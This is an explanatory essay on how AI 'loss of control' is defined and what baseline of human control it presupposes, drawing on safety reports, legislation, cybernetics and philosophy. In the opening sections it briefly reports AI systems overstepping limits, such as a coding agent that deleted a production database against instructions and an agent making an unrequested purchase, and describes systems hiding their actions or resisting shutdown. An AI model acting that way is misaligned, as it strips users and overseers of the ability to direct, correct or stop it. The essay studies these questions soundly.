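# What baseline of human control does the idea of losing control to AI assume?

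## What "losing control to AI" is taken to mean

In writing about artificial intelligence, "loss of control" usually means that people can no longer direct AI systems, or can no longer direct their own affairs because of what those systems do. The worry is about as old as computing, and Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all voiced it. Turing cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), although, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), the machines in the novel never take control. Experts disagree widely about how likely such a loss is. Some think it could end in the marginalisation or extinction of humanity, while others find it implausible. Since 2025, the phrase has appeared in a Californian statute, a bill before the U.S. Senate and a European code of practice.

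The claim that people have lost control compares a later state, in which they lack control, with an earlier one, the baseline, in which they had it. The official definitions describe the later state at some length, including runaway systems and failed oversight, but hardly any describe the baseline. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even people who write extensively about the subject do not first establish what control is and what exactly is being lost. The omission is easy to overlook because most readers assume they know what it means to control a machine. It matters more when the warnings are about civilisation, because a few critics hold that people never controlled it in the first place.

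### The official definitions

The most widely used definition comes from a review of the science, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The review has two editions, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice that helps makers of the most advanced general-purpose models comply with the EU's AI Act.

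The American texts are more scattered. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collected many of them. California's Senate Bill 53, now law, lists loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that AI developers should identify, respond to and report. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September of that year, would have the Department of Energy assess how likely loss-of-control scenarios are. The research organisation RAND gave its own definition in a report on emergency preparedness.

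| Text | What is under control | Who has the control | Getting it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 edition | General-purpose AI systems | "Anyone" | "No clear path" |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 edition | General-purpose AI systems | "Anyone" | "Extremely costly or impossible" |
| EU Code of Practice | A model | "Humans" | No condition |
| California's SB 53 | A developer's AI, by implication | The developer, by implication | Open; the developer has a duty to respond |
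| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | An AI system | "Human designers or operators" | No condition |
| RAND | An autonomous, general-purpose AI | "Human oversight" | No condition |

Every entry in the second column is a piece of software. The glossaries of the Safety Report come closest to describing the state before control is lost, and they also define control as an ability that someone has over one system. In 2025 it was the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it misbehaves. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues changed it to the ability "to influence the behaviour of a system in a desired way", with adjusting and halting as examples. The newer definition is easier to meet, since parents often influence a teenager in desired ways but few would say they are in control of the teenager.

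The 2025 edition also states outright that existing AI systems are not capable of undermining human control. This implicitly sets the baseline at the present day, so the baseline shifts over time. By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of research aims, included evidence that current systems use limited control-undermining capabilities in certain scenarios, but none that they could cause a full loss of control.

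The definitions disagree more than the third column shows. Suppose a criminal steals a model from its developer and runs it on private servers, where it obeys every order. The developer no longer controls the model, but the criminal does, so it is not outside "anyone's" control and the Safety Report's definition does not apply. The Hawley–Blumenthal definition, which Stix and colleagues quote in full, covers any system that operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended, so it plausibly does apply unless the criminal counts as an operator.

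That bill also comes closest to describing a state before the loss, though only indirectly, by listing ways a system can go wrong, such as behaving contrary to its instructions or programming, deviating from rules, altering its safety constraints without authorisation, pursuing unintended goals, or subverting oversight or shutdown. The implied baseline is a machine that does exactly what its makers intended. Probably no one has ever had that with a large language model. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* mentions an early version of a leading chatbot that occasionally threatened its users, which nobody had intended. On a literal reading of the bill, a chatbot like that was a loss-of-control scenario from its first day, because only the last item on the list, unpredictable behaviour, has a condition about harm to humanity.

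The texts also differ on whether a loss of control must be irreversible. The phrase "no clear path to regaining control" leaves unclear whether a loss counts if recovery is possible but very costly. The main text of the 2026 edition counts it, though the glossary keeps the old wording. The distinction between costly and impossible recovery is central for people who plan emergency responses, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* bases its taxonomy on it. Responders can still act when recovery is costly, but when it is impossible, whatever future results is locked in indefinitely, even if it does not involve extinction.

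The EU Code defines the risk as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", without requiring that control be hard to regain. It does mention risks that are "difficult or impossible to reverse", but only in a list of characteristics that contribute to a systemic risk, separate from the essential ones. Stix and colleagues show how broad this definition is with two incidents. A coding agent wiped a company's production database after its users had told it to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. The users could not reliably direct either system, so under a literal reading of the Code, loss of control has already happened. Under the Safety Report's definition it has not, because the users easily regained control.

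Stix and colleagues think the drafters cannot have meant anything so broad, because the Code is about systemic risks, which must have a significant impact on the European market. They are probably right about the intention, but "reliably" still has no threshold, and a baseline would have to specify how much reliability people had to begin with.

### Active and passive loss

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* gives the fullest account of how control might be lost, and divides the scenarios into two kinds. In one, active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by obscuring what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. Someone may design or instruct a system to do this. A few AI researchers hold that humanity ought to cede control to superior machines, and one founder of modern machine learning has written that "we should not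 resist succession". The more common fear is misalignment, in which a system tends to act against the intentions of its developers and users without anyone having planned it.

Passive loss of control happens when people delegate important decisions to systems that decide too fast, or in too complex or opaque a way, for meaningful oversight, or when they trust the systems so much that they stop checking. In neither case does a system resist human control. Competition encourages both, since a company or government that reviews every decision may fall behind one that doesn't.

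Researchers have mostly studied active loss that nobody intends. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues limit their chapter on loss of control to active scenarios and cover some passive ones under risks to human autonomy. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) is narrower still. It focuses on unintentional active loss, which it calls "loss of control from power-seeking AI". The Singapore Consensus, by contrast, explicitly includes both active and passive loss.

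The preference for active loss is understandable because the comparison is simple. An operator could have stopped the system on Monday, and on Tuesday the system prevents it. In passive loss, the off switch may still work, but people have lost the habit of using it or the knowledge of when to. The official definitions don't cover whether an ability that people still have but never use counts as lost.

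Passive loss of control can sometimes be measured, though. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors received AI support for detecting tumours. Three months later, their ability to find tumours without the support had dropped by 6%. The study covers only one skill in one group of doctors, which is far narrower than the fate of humanity, but it includes a baseline measurement, which the large scenarios lack. For whole societies, Bengio and colleagues offer a suitable term, "collective autonomy", meaning a group's effective capacity to form and act on shared beliefs, values and goals, but they don't include it in their definition of a loss-of-control scenario.

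### Apollo Research's three degrees

Because the definitions disagreed, Stix and colleagues looked at the scenarios researchers use to describe a loss of control in detail. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies and applied three filters. First, a passage had to explain how an AI system could bring about some outcome, as a narrative or a detailed argument. Second, it had to fit at least one of four definitions, from the Safety Report, the EU Code, the Senate bill and the 2025 Singapore Consensus. Forty scenarios passed these two filters. Third, the outcome had to be concrete enough for the team to estimate its economic cost, which left 12. Four of these end in human extinction, two are engineered pandemics and two are failures of critical infrastructure. The rest are a large-scale war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass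 manipulation.

The team placed the 12 on a graph with two axes. Severity stands for how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence stands for how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way; they compare this to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, without having to stand the fallen ones up again. Economic cost serves as a proxy for both, on a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

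An event that costs $550 trillion therefore scores 100, as do the extinction scenarios. The lower boundary is about $1.4 billion, which scores 62. It comes from a 2011 risk assessment by the U.S. Department of Homeland Security and others, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more. The Apollo team adjusted that figure for inflation.

The two boundaries separate three degrees. "Deviation", below the lower boundary, covers harm or inconvenience that people can contain fairly easily, such as the wiped database. "Bounded loss of control" covers great damage that people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict loss of control" is maximal and permanent, with extinction as the main example. Of the 12 scenarios, eight are bounded, four are strict and none is a deviation. Stix and colleagues infer that people who write about loss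 of control do not mean the everyday failures of today's systems, and they drop deviation from the rest of their analysis.

This is useful as a map of what researchers write about, but the graph is weaker than it looks. The team could not put a separate dollar figure on persistence, so they used the same figure for both axes, and all the points must fall on a diagonal. The graph therefore cannot show a terrible event that is over in an hour, or a mild one that nobody can stop. Twelve scenarios are also very few, and extinction may be over-represented because its cost is unusually easy to calculate, as the authors point out.

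A more basic limit for the question of baselines is that the Apollo scale measures only the harm that follows from losing control. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, distinguish two views in the literature: that losing control is a harm in itself, and that it is a hazardous condition which may or may not lead to harm. A world in which AI systems gradually took over every important decision while everybody grew richer would have no place on the scale's graph. Stix and colleagues put human disempowerment out of scope because of its "uncertain nature", and this excludes gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence with no seizure of power. Yet they also warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which it is hard to say at what point control was lost. Gradual disempowerment fits that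 warning best, but their method cannot detect it.

### Control over what?

Chin and colleagues separate losing control of AI systems from losing the ability to influence the world in desired ways. They observe that writers often imply that the first leads to the second without making clear how. We can further distinguish three things that people might control. Control over a system is the ability to direct, modify or shut down a particular machine or AI system. Control over the course of technology is the ability to decide which technologies people develop, when, and in what form. Control over the future is humanity's ability to choose its own long-run direction.

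The official definitions are almost entirely about the first. The outcomes that make them urgent, the marginalisation or extinction of humanity, belong to the third. The literature on the second is older, and most of it is not about AI. Autonomous technology is the idea that technology follows a course of its own, which people serve more than they direct. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along a largely fixed path, that it shapes society, or both. According to the social construction of technology (SCOT), social groups settle the form a technology takes through negotiation, and the form could have been different.

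People can lose one of these kinds of control and keep another. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, and discovers a dangerous flaw a month later. By then thousands of people have copies that the company cannot recall, so it has lost control of that system. Each owner can still switch off their own copy, so the model is not outside everyone's control. The company can also decide against a successor, and a legislature can forbid such releases, so they keep whatever control they had over the course of technology. Humanity may also have the same long-run choices as before. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* points to a real parallel in computer viruses, which have long been able to spread almost irreversibly and in large numbers without causing the internet to collapse.

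Conversely, a company that is in control under every definition in the table may have almost no control over the course of technology. For example, a company might be able to shut down every model it has ever made. Its directors would like to stop building stronger ones, but they continue because they are sure that a rival will carry on if they stop. Testing the company's off switches would not reveal this lack of control.

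## What it takes to be in control of something

The directors who keep building because their rivals would carry on without them affect the course of technology, but control requires more than having an effect. Philosophers and engineers have tried in several ways to say what else it requires.

In *Elbow Room* (1984), his book on free will, the philosopher Daniel Dennett says that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants it to be in. Someone with the remote controls a television because they can put it on any channel they like. The definition covers only B's normal states, so controlling a television doesn't require being able to make it fly.

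This rules out several things that people confuse with control. A camper whose cigarette starts a forest fire has caused the fire but cannot choose where it spreads. Astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second but cannot delay it. Someone with influence can make a difference to an outcome without being able to bring about the one they want. A voter has a little influence over an election and a rich donor has more, but neither can decide who wins. Power is harder to separate from control because people often use the word to mean control over others. But if power means the ability to produce large effects, someone can have a lot of it and still have little control. For example, a government can wreck its economy in a month but cannot make it grow by exactly 3% a year.

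Dennett's definition leaves open how A manages to steer B when the rest of the world keeps interfering.

### Feedback and requisite variety

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named the field of cybernetics in 1948, thought of control, as Chin and colleagues summarise him, as the use of communication and feedback to regulate a system's behaviour towards a goal. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the set point, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. Because it responds to the measured temperature, it can deal with a cold night that nobody forecast. But more complex feedback systems can easily elude even well-trained operators, according to *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, an essay on what controlling technology could mean. A feedback loop also steers the system towards whatever target it has, even a badly chosen one, a problem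 Wiener warned about in 1960.

A controller with a perfect feedback loop can still fail if it has too few ways to respond. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out how many responses a controller needs in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He imagined a game between D, the disturbances, and R, the regulator. D picks a row of a table, R sees the row and picks a column, and the letter where the row and column meet is the outcome.

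| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

If R wants *a*, it answers 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ, and gets *a* every time. It can get *b* or *c* just as dependably. Ashby calls this complete control of the outcome, and it amounts to what Dennett asks for. In Ashby's next example, R can always force *a*, can only sometimes get *b*, and can never get *c*. That regulator can hold the outcome steady at *a*, but nobody who wanted *c* would say they had control. Ashby separates choosing the target from achieving it by adding a controller, C, who chooses the target and whom R obeys. If R can hit any target that C sets, C has complete control.

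His law covers tables in which no outcome appears twice in the same column. This means that if R always gave the same response, different disturbances would always lead to different outcomes. Suppose there are 12 possible disturbances and R has 4 responses. Any given outcome appears at most once in each of the 4 columns, so R can use it to answer at most 4 of the disturbances. To answer all 12, R has to accept at least 12 ÷ 4 = 3 different outcomes, however cleverly it plays. Holding the outcome to one would take at least 12 responses. In general,

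number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

or, if V stands for the logarithm of each number, V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses). This is the law of requisite variety, "variety" being the number of distinct possibilities. Ashby thought it obvious in simple cases. A press photographer whose subjects call for twenty combinations of distance and exposure needs a camera with at least twenty settings.

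The law sets only the minimum number of responses a regulator needs, so a regulator with 12 responses may still lack the right ones. A new invention could not overturn the law, because it is a theorem about how letters can be arranged in a table. Experiments can only show which table applies to a given situation.

The condition that no outcome repeats within a column often fails outside the textbook, because many disturbances lead to the same outcome even if nobody responds. If each outcome could appear up to three times in a column, R's 4 responses might be enough to hold all 12 disturbances to a single outcome. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a short reference page on cybernetics, calls this buffering and subtracts a further term, K, for it. A tortoise's shell, in one of Ashby's examples, makes a great variety of bites harmless while the tortoise sits still, whereas a fencer without armour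 has to parry every thrust. So the number of things that can happen in a society is not enough to prove that nobody can control it, since one would also have to know how many of them call for a different response.

Ashby wrote that Hitler, whose control over Germany was commonly called total, had only one man's capacity as a regulator, though he allowed that the future would have to test this. The claim is a useful reminder that power is not the same as control, but it leaves out the many officials who dealt with disturbances on Hitler's behalf. Under Ashby's own distinction between C and R, a dictator needs only enough capacity to set the targets, if other people can meet them. How much he controls then depends on how able those people are and whether they do what he wants.

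### Keeping a system within limits

Safety engineers usually need to keep a system out of certain states, rather than be able to put it into any state they like. Nancy Leveson's method for analysing accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), builds on this idea. As Barrett and colleagues describe it, a controller's job is to keep a system within specific bounds, called safety constraints, and control is lost when the system leaves them. An analyst begins with the losses that people want to prevent, such as deaths or an economic collapse, and the hazards, which are system states that can lead to those losses. The analyst then models who or what controls what. Barrett and colleagues then look for problems in the controller's decision rule, its model of the process, the process itself, and the sensors, the actuators and the delays between them.

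STAMP is useful because it can explain accidents in which nothing breaks. A tank can overflow even though its alarm rang on time and its valve closed on command, because the message took ten minutes to reach the operator. Barrett and colleagues likewise argue that AI systems may become hazardous as a whole even if each one operates just as its developers trained it to.

STAMP requires less of a controller than Dennett does, because the controller only has to be able to keep a plant safe. It also takes the safety constraints as given. A nuclear power station might run within its constraints for forty years next to a town that had voted against building it. The station would be under control the whole time, even though the townspeople had no control over whether it was there. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in the framework they derive from STAMP. It assumes that AI systems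 exist and covers control over them, but it leaves aside whether anyone should train or deploy them, and so does not cover control over the course of technology.

### Partial control

Most real control is incomplete, and *A new control problem?* (Nyholm 2022) describes how. Control can be direct or indirect. People can raise an arm just by deciding to, but they can lift a bad mood only indirectly, for example by listening to jazz or running in the forest if they know that tends to cheer them up. Control can also be more or less robust, depending on the range of circumstances in which it holds. A skilled driver keeps control of the car when it rains or when she is tired, while a poor one may need to be well rested and on a dry road.

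Nyholm also finds at least five aspects of control in the literature:

- whether the thing follows one's values, wishes or instructions;
- whether, and in how much detail, one understands it;
- whether one can monitor it;
- whether one can intervene, and how precisely, how often and how easily;
- whether one can change, update or stop it.

Someone who had all of these fully, in every circumstance, would have the most control possible. Usually people have each to some degree, and different people have different ones.

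The official definitions of loss of control cover only part of this list. The EU Code's "direct, modify, or shut down" covers intervening and stopping, and perhaps obedience to instructions. The 2025 Safety Report adds oversight, which is monitoring. Neither requires anyone to understand the system, and understanding is the aspect of control people have least of with AI. Nyholm notes that some systems are black boxes because nobody can fully make sense of the patterns in their neural networks. One argument for giving understanding more weight comes from a theorem that Ashby published with Roger Conant in 1970, which holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Chin and colleagues take this to mean that whoever makes the decisions needs a good model of what they are trying to affect. But the model only has to cover the features that matter for the goal, just as most people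 can drive a car without being able to explain its gearbox.

### Setting goals and getting them

The definitions so far concern control *of* something, whereas Chin and colleagues start from what people want, because a farmer who has a splendid harvest but cannot cook will still go hungry. They define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" that are not already certain to be met, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of states, that an "entity" desires. The entity may be a person, a company, a loose community such as mathematicians, or even an AI if it behaves in a sufficiently goal-directed way. The "system" is whatever the entity uses to reach its goals. The two can overlap, as when a teacher is part of her own method of teaching.

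They list four requirements. The entity must be able to set goals and to replace them when they fail or stop being worthwhile. The system must have a working control loop that repeatedly senses the surroundings, decides what to do and intervenes. It must also have what Ashby called requisite variety, meaning enough different responses to handle the disturbances it faces. If parts of the system have goals of their own, these must agree well enough with the goals of the whole. For example, a lorry driver's wish to learn the guitar doesn't conflict with the delivery company's goals unless it interferes with his driving.

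The requirements can conflict. Drivers whose company gives them more freedom are better able to deal with closed roads, but also to do things the company doesn't want. Strict rules make them less able to do either. Chin and colleagues relate this to what the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci calls the control paradox, in which people have to give up control at one level to keep it at another. A manager who dictates every step to a team of researchers controls their working day, but may well prevent them from making the discovery she hired them to make.

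A weakness of the definition is that Chin and colleagues let the context, and whoever sets the goals, determine what counts as "plausible" and "reliable". A prisoner who has learned to want only what the guards allow sets attainable goals and achieves nearly all of them. It would be odd to conclude that he is in control of his life. Chin and colleagues can reply that he has lost the ability to set goals in many areas, which they count as a partial loss of control. But to see this, one has to consider the goals he might have had as well as those he has. Dennett's "whichever" includes those possible goals from the start, but it also makes control very rare.

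### Four test cases

The theories can be tried out on a thermostat, a chauffeur, a shepherd and the sunrise.

A thermostat keeps an office within two degrees of 20°C. Under STAMP it is a controller, and in Ashby's game it plays R. For Chin and colleagues it is not in control of anything, because it did not choose the 20 degrees. The person who turned the dial did, and is in control as long as the system has enough variety. The system would not have enough if the heater were too weak for a blizzard, if the thermostat took a reading only once a year, or if someone had configured a strong enough heater never to run at full power. Chin and colleagues call what a system can do its intrinsic variety and what it will do its effective variety, and they count only effective variety towards control. This settles a question that the official definitions leave open, whether people have lost an ability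 they still have but never use. On this account, an off switch that nobody has needed yet is part of people's control, unless nobody would dare or think to press it.

Nyholm uses a chauffeur as an example of indirect control. A passenger who says where to go determines the car's direction, even if she can't drive, and can look out of the window to check it. Her control depends on the chauffeur's willingness and skill, and if he decides to go somewhere else, she has no control over the steering. All control through other people has this weakness, including a voter's control through a minister and a board's control through its engineers. Such control can still be real. Most chauffeurs consistently go where their passengers ask, and a passenger who can count on that has control that meets any sensible standard of reliability.

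A shepherd with a dog can bring a flock of sheep into a pen, though at any moment he has no direct control over most of them. Chin and colleagues use the case to show that controlling a whole does not require controlling each part. A hundred sheep can scatter in vastly more ways than one man and a dog can respond to, but the case does not violate Ashby's law, because sheep bunch together when a dog approaches. This removes most of the variety before the shepherd has to do anything. The same method would fail with a hundred cats, which do not bunch together. Whether the shepherd is in control also depends on whether B in Dennett's definition is the flock or a single sheep, since he can put the flock in any field he likes but may not be able to put one particular ewe on the left.

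If control meant only getting the result you want, anyone who wants the sun to rise tomorrow would control the sunrise. Chin and colleagues exclude this case because the sun would rise whatever anyone did. Dennett's definition also excludes it, because nobody drives the sun. A long run of good outcomes is therefore poor evidence of control unless people's actions brought it about. For the same reason, Chin and colleagues do not count a lottery winner, who was merely lucky, as being in control of her winnings.

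### The view that societies cannot be controlled

Steven Watson and Erik Brezovec (2025), in *Autopoietic programs in an autopoietic ecology*, deny that anyone can control a social system from outside. They build on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who regarded social systems as autopoietic, meaning that they continually produce themselves out of their own operations. On this view, a political system or a public debate responds to outside events according to its own workings, so outsiders can "perturb" it but cannot dictate its response. Chin and colleagues quote Watson and Brezovec as calling control a collapsing "fantasy" and comparing political systems to "turbulent ecologies". In place of control they recommend "attunement", which means observing how a system operates and intervening in ways that fit its logic.

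Chin and colleagues reply that attunement looks a lot like indirect control. A delivery company gets its parcels delivered by watching what its drivers do, setting limits and offering a bonus for on-time arrival, without controlling the drivers' physical movements. They conclude that the disagreement is partly about framing, since Watson and Brezovec stress what outsiders cannot do, while Chin and colleagues stress what remains possible. Giving up the word "control" would also make it impossible to distinguish someone who can steer a system towards their goals from someone who can't.

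The reply is correct, but limited. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed the idea of autopoiesis, or self-production, to describe living things, which include sheep. A shepherd only perturbs his sheep, and their own nervous systems determine how they respond. He still gets them into the pen because he knows what they will do. Self-production alone therefore can't rule out control.

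Unlike sheep, however, people find out what those steering them are trying to achieve and change their behaviour, so what worked for a government last year may not work again. A central bank cannot order shops to hold their prices, but it can raise interest rates, watch what happens and adjust. Whether that is attunement or indirect control depends on how regularly inflation ends up where the bank wants it. How often such steering succeeds is an empirical question that neither side can settle with a theory of what systems are. Some interventions will fall well short of control in any case. In *Contingency signals*, a letter about his theory, Watson (2025) writes that a political order lasts only as long as its economic, technological and environmental supports hold up, and collapses when they shift too fast for it to reorganise. Removing those supports would take a great deal of power and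 could bring the order down, but whoever did it would have no say over what came next.

### Whose control, and at what level

Nobody has absolute control on any of these accounts. Chin and colleagues give several reasons: no goal is certain to be achieved, no control loop is free of faults, no system has a response to everything that could happen, and anyone who works through other people hands some control to them. If losing control meant having less than absolute control, everyone would have lost it already. Control therefore has to be a matter of degree, and losing it has to mean a substantial drop from an earlier level.

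Control also always belongs to someone at some level, such as a driver or the company he works for. When a delivery company's drivers go on strike, the company loses control of its deliveries and the drivers gain some over their pay, so there is no single answer to whether "people" have more control than before. Losing control at a low level need not mean losing it at a higher one. When a road closes, a driver may lose control of his schedule while the company sends the parcels by rail and still delivers them as promised. Control can also be lost at the higher level but not the lower, as when a driver handles his lorry perfectly in the week his employer goes bankrupt.

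A statement such as "people control AI" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which people, which aspects of AI they can determine, how reliably, and under what conditions.

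## The argument that humanity never controlled its future

Many warnings about AI name humanity as the holder of control and the future as the thing it controls. "Humanity is currently in control of its own fate," the philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), adding that chimpanzees and blackbirds are not. A few critics answer that humanity never has been either. Their argument has four steps:

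1. People can lose only what they once had.
2. The control that AI puts at risk is humanity's control over technology or over its own future.
3. Humanity never had that control.
4. So humanity cannot lose it to AI.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true and "control" means the same thing throughout. The first premise is less obvious than it sounds, since people also talk of losing a chance they never took. But critics focus mostly on the third.

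### Engineers as agents of mutation

For most of his forty years as an engineer, Edward A. Lee believed that the software he designed came purely from his own decisions. In *Are We Losing Control?* (2021), he compares this to taking personal credit for a bag of groceries and overlooking the farms, the car and the economic system behind it. He calls the mistake "digital creationism", the belief that technology is designed from the top down, with an intentional human decision behind every feature.

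In Lee's view, software evolves, and engineers are "agents of mutation". An engineer varies something that already exists, using programming languages, libraries and message boards that affect the result more than the engineer's intentions do. The public adopts some variations and ignores others, and engineers then vary the ones that spread. Lee cites the French philosopher Alain, who wrote that boatbuilders in Brittany copy the boats that come back, so the sea itself fashions the boats. Unlike the sea, users are changed by what they select. Lee calls this coevolution, since Facebook changes its users, who then change Facebook. He suggests that teenagers may have done more to shape Facebook than its engineers did, and that its design might have been entirely different if users had been happy to pay for it.

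This makes him doubt laws that constrain only companies. Privacy laws, he says, have mostly produced small print and annoying pop-ups, because users give up their privacy even when the small print states what will happen to it. He expects more from incentives, penalties and public education, which can nudge users as well as companies. He answers no to the question in his title: "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have."

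Evolution does not rule out control, however. A dog breeder can't order a mutation, but she can get shorter legs within a few generations by choosing which dogs breed. Similarly, Facebook's managers could test two versions of a feature and keep the one that held people's attention better. They had a good deal of control over the product, but nobody was selecting for or against its effect on elections. Lee's argument is therefore a better account of side effects than of technology as a whole.

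Lee also ends by urging readers not to give up, because gentle nudging can redirect even a supertanker. But a crew that can reliably redirect a supertanker is in control of it. If nudging a technology works that well, Lee has described indirect control, like a central bank's control over inflation, and his claim that we never had control is wrong. He has described only influence if the results are unpredictable. His image of a car on roads that rearrange themselves at every turn fits his argument better.

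### Nobody chose farming

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, makes a similar case about the whole of human history. He points out that over the past ten thousand years, no one decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, that states would grow more complex, that slavery would become common, or that diseases would spread and social hierarchies harden. People do not seem to have chosen the modern world either, or even to have understood it as it emerged. He argues this is because no generation really gets to choose the future as long as there is strong competition or a lot of random drift.

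*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023), a paper by Guive Assadi that Garfinkel supervised, explains how farming could have spread without anyone choosing it. Farmers got more food from a given piece of land than foragers did, so their populations grew larger and they tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming, or die. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases, so most people would probably have rejected the change if asked. Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because no one made the decision. He offers this account as no more than a plausible reading of the archaeological and genetic evidence, but the argument requires only that competition could work this way.

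Each band of foragers could decide whether to plant crops, but not whether its neighbours would, and in the long run the neighbours' choice mattered more. Garfinkel observes that the first farmers did not settle down because they had come to favour slavery or to mind disease less. Any changes in values came largely after the shift to farming. He guesses that without technological and economic change, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed from that of 10,000 BC less than half as much as it did.

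Farming was a huge change that nobody controlled, but it does not show that humanity has never controlled its future. Stone Age people had no means of coordinating across a continent, and Assadi thinks this limits what we can infer from their case about our own. He gives examples of deliberate choices that shaped events for centuries, such as political constitutions and many features of the world religions. Many countries also restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably cost them money. This suggests that countries that make unprofitable choices do not always lose out to competitors, or at least not quickly. Garfinkel himself accepts that some groups, such as the early Christians, have had a fairly lasting influence. That influence probably did not amount to control, since the early Christians neither chose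 the Crusades nor could have foreseen them.

### Control over the future and control over one's life

The second premise, about which kind of control is at stake, is false under the official definitions of loss of control, which concern the ability to direct or stop an AI system. Operators have that ability with most systems today, so they can lose it, no matter how little say the hunter-gatherers had in the spread of farming.

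The premise fits warnings about civilisation better, but one of Garfinkel's examples casts doubt even on this. In the film *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep people in pods and feed them a simulated world. Garfinkel suggests that these people may have nearly as much say in the long-run future as Stone Age hunter-gatherers did, but far less in how they live. A hunter-gatherer could decide where to look for food and whether to leave a band she disliked, even though she could not decide what the world would be like in a thousand years. Anyone who fears a future like the film's is therefore afraid of losing control over their own life, which many people do have.

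Not everyone has had control over their own life, though. A slave on a Roman estate had very little, and slavery is on Garfinkel's list of things that nobody chose. Anyone who uses personal control as the baseline therefore has to specify whose life they mean, and in what period.

Because "losing control of our future" is so ambiguous, Garfinkel proposes three sharper versions of the worry, each a way things might turn out if people handle AI badly:

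- Even the most powerful individuals might have unusually little influence over their own lives or the world around them.
- Future people might be unusually dissatisfied with the world they live in.
- Humanity may have a rare opportunity to take control of its future, by coordinating closely and then locking certain things in, and it might miss that opportunity.

The first version would be new, because in past societies where most people were powerless, someone usually still held power, such as a king, a landlord or a party secretary. The second is about how good the future is, not who controls it. The future could be far worse than the present without anyone having had less say in it, and Garfinkel insists on keeping the two questions separate. The third starts from the premise that humanity has never controlled its future, so the four-step argument does not count against it. However, missing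 the opportunity to take control would be bad only if the generation that took it would have chosen something better than what happens by default.

All three concerns could come true even if every AI system did roughly what its users intended. Garfinkel compares a missed opportunity to coordinate with the failure of the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. The plan failed because of politics, and better reactor design would not have saved it. Accepting his argument is therefore no reason to stop worrying about AI, and he says he doesn't mean to play down any of the three concerns. But someone who had assumed that aligning AI systems would be almost enough to put humanity in control of its future should value alignment research somewhat less and work on cooperation somewhat more.

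### Who "we" are

Lee also objects to the word "we". He calls the idea of 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything "patently absurd", and asks whether "we" really means the engineers of Silicon Valley, the investors of Wall Street or the politicians.

Large numbers alone do not make collective control absurd. List (2021) holds that organised collectives such as corporations, courts and states can be goal-directed agents in their own right, and some states have more than a billion members. On the theory that the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed together, a group is an agent if it has something that works like beliefs about its surroundings, something that works like goals, and the capacity to act when the two don't match. Pettit adds that the members must be organised to follow an authorised spokesperson, or a voice that they construct together, for instance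 by voting. The group can then make commitments and honour them.

A company meets these conditions because its board adopts a plan, its staff carry it out, and the company can sign a contract and pay damages if it breaks it. Humanity does not, because no procedure turns eight billion opinions into a single position and nobody can sign anything on the species' behalf. The United Nations comes closest, but its members are governments, which are free to ignore most General Assembly resolutions.

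A group that isn't an agent may still be able to do things. Stephanie Collins (2022), in *Abilities and Obligations*, gives the example of a mob that storms the Capitol. The rioters have no common set of beliefs and aims, and none of them could storm the building alone, but together they can. She argues that humanity can make the Earth uninhabitable in the same way. She gives three reasons for saying that the group itself has the ability. The individual contributions work only in combination. The ability would remain if the contributors changed, for example if one person stopped flying and another began to cut down trees. And the group's ability explains the outcome better than a long list of what each person did.

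Yet Collins also argues that large groups of this kind cannot make decisions. She concludes that humanity has no obligation to alleviate global warming, although it is probably able to. Her argument is about obligation, but the inability to make decisions also matters for control. On Dennett's account, a controller can put a thing into whichever state it wants, and Chin and colleagues require an entity that sets goals. If Collins is right, humanity has immense power over the planet but does not control it, because it cannot decide collectively how to use that power, and Lee is right to that extent.

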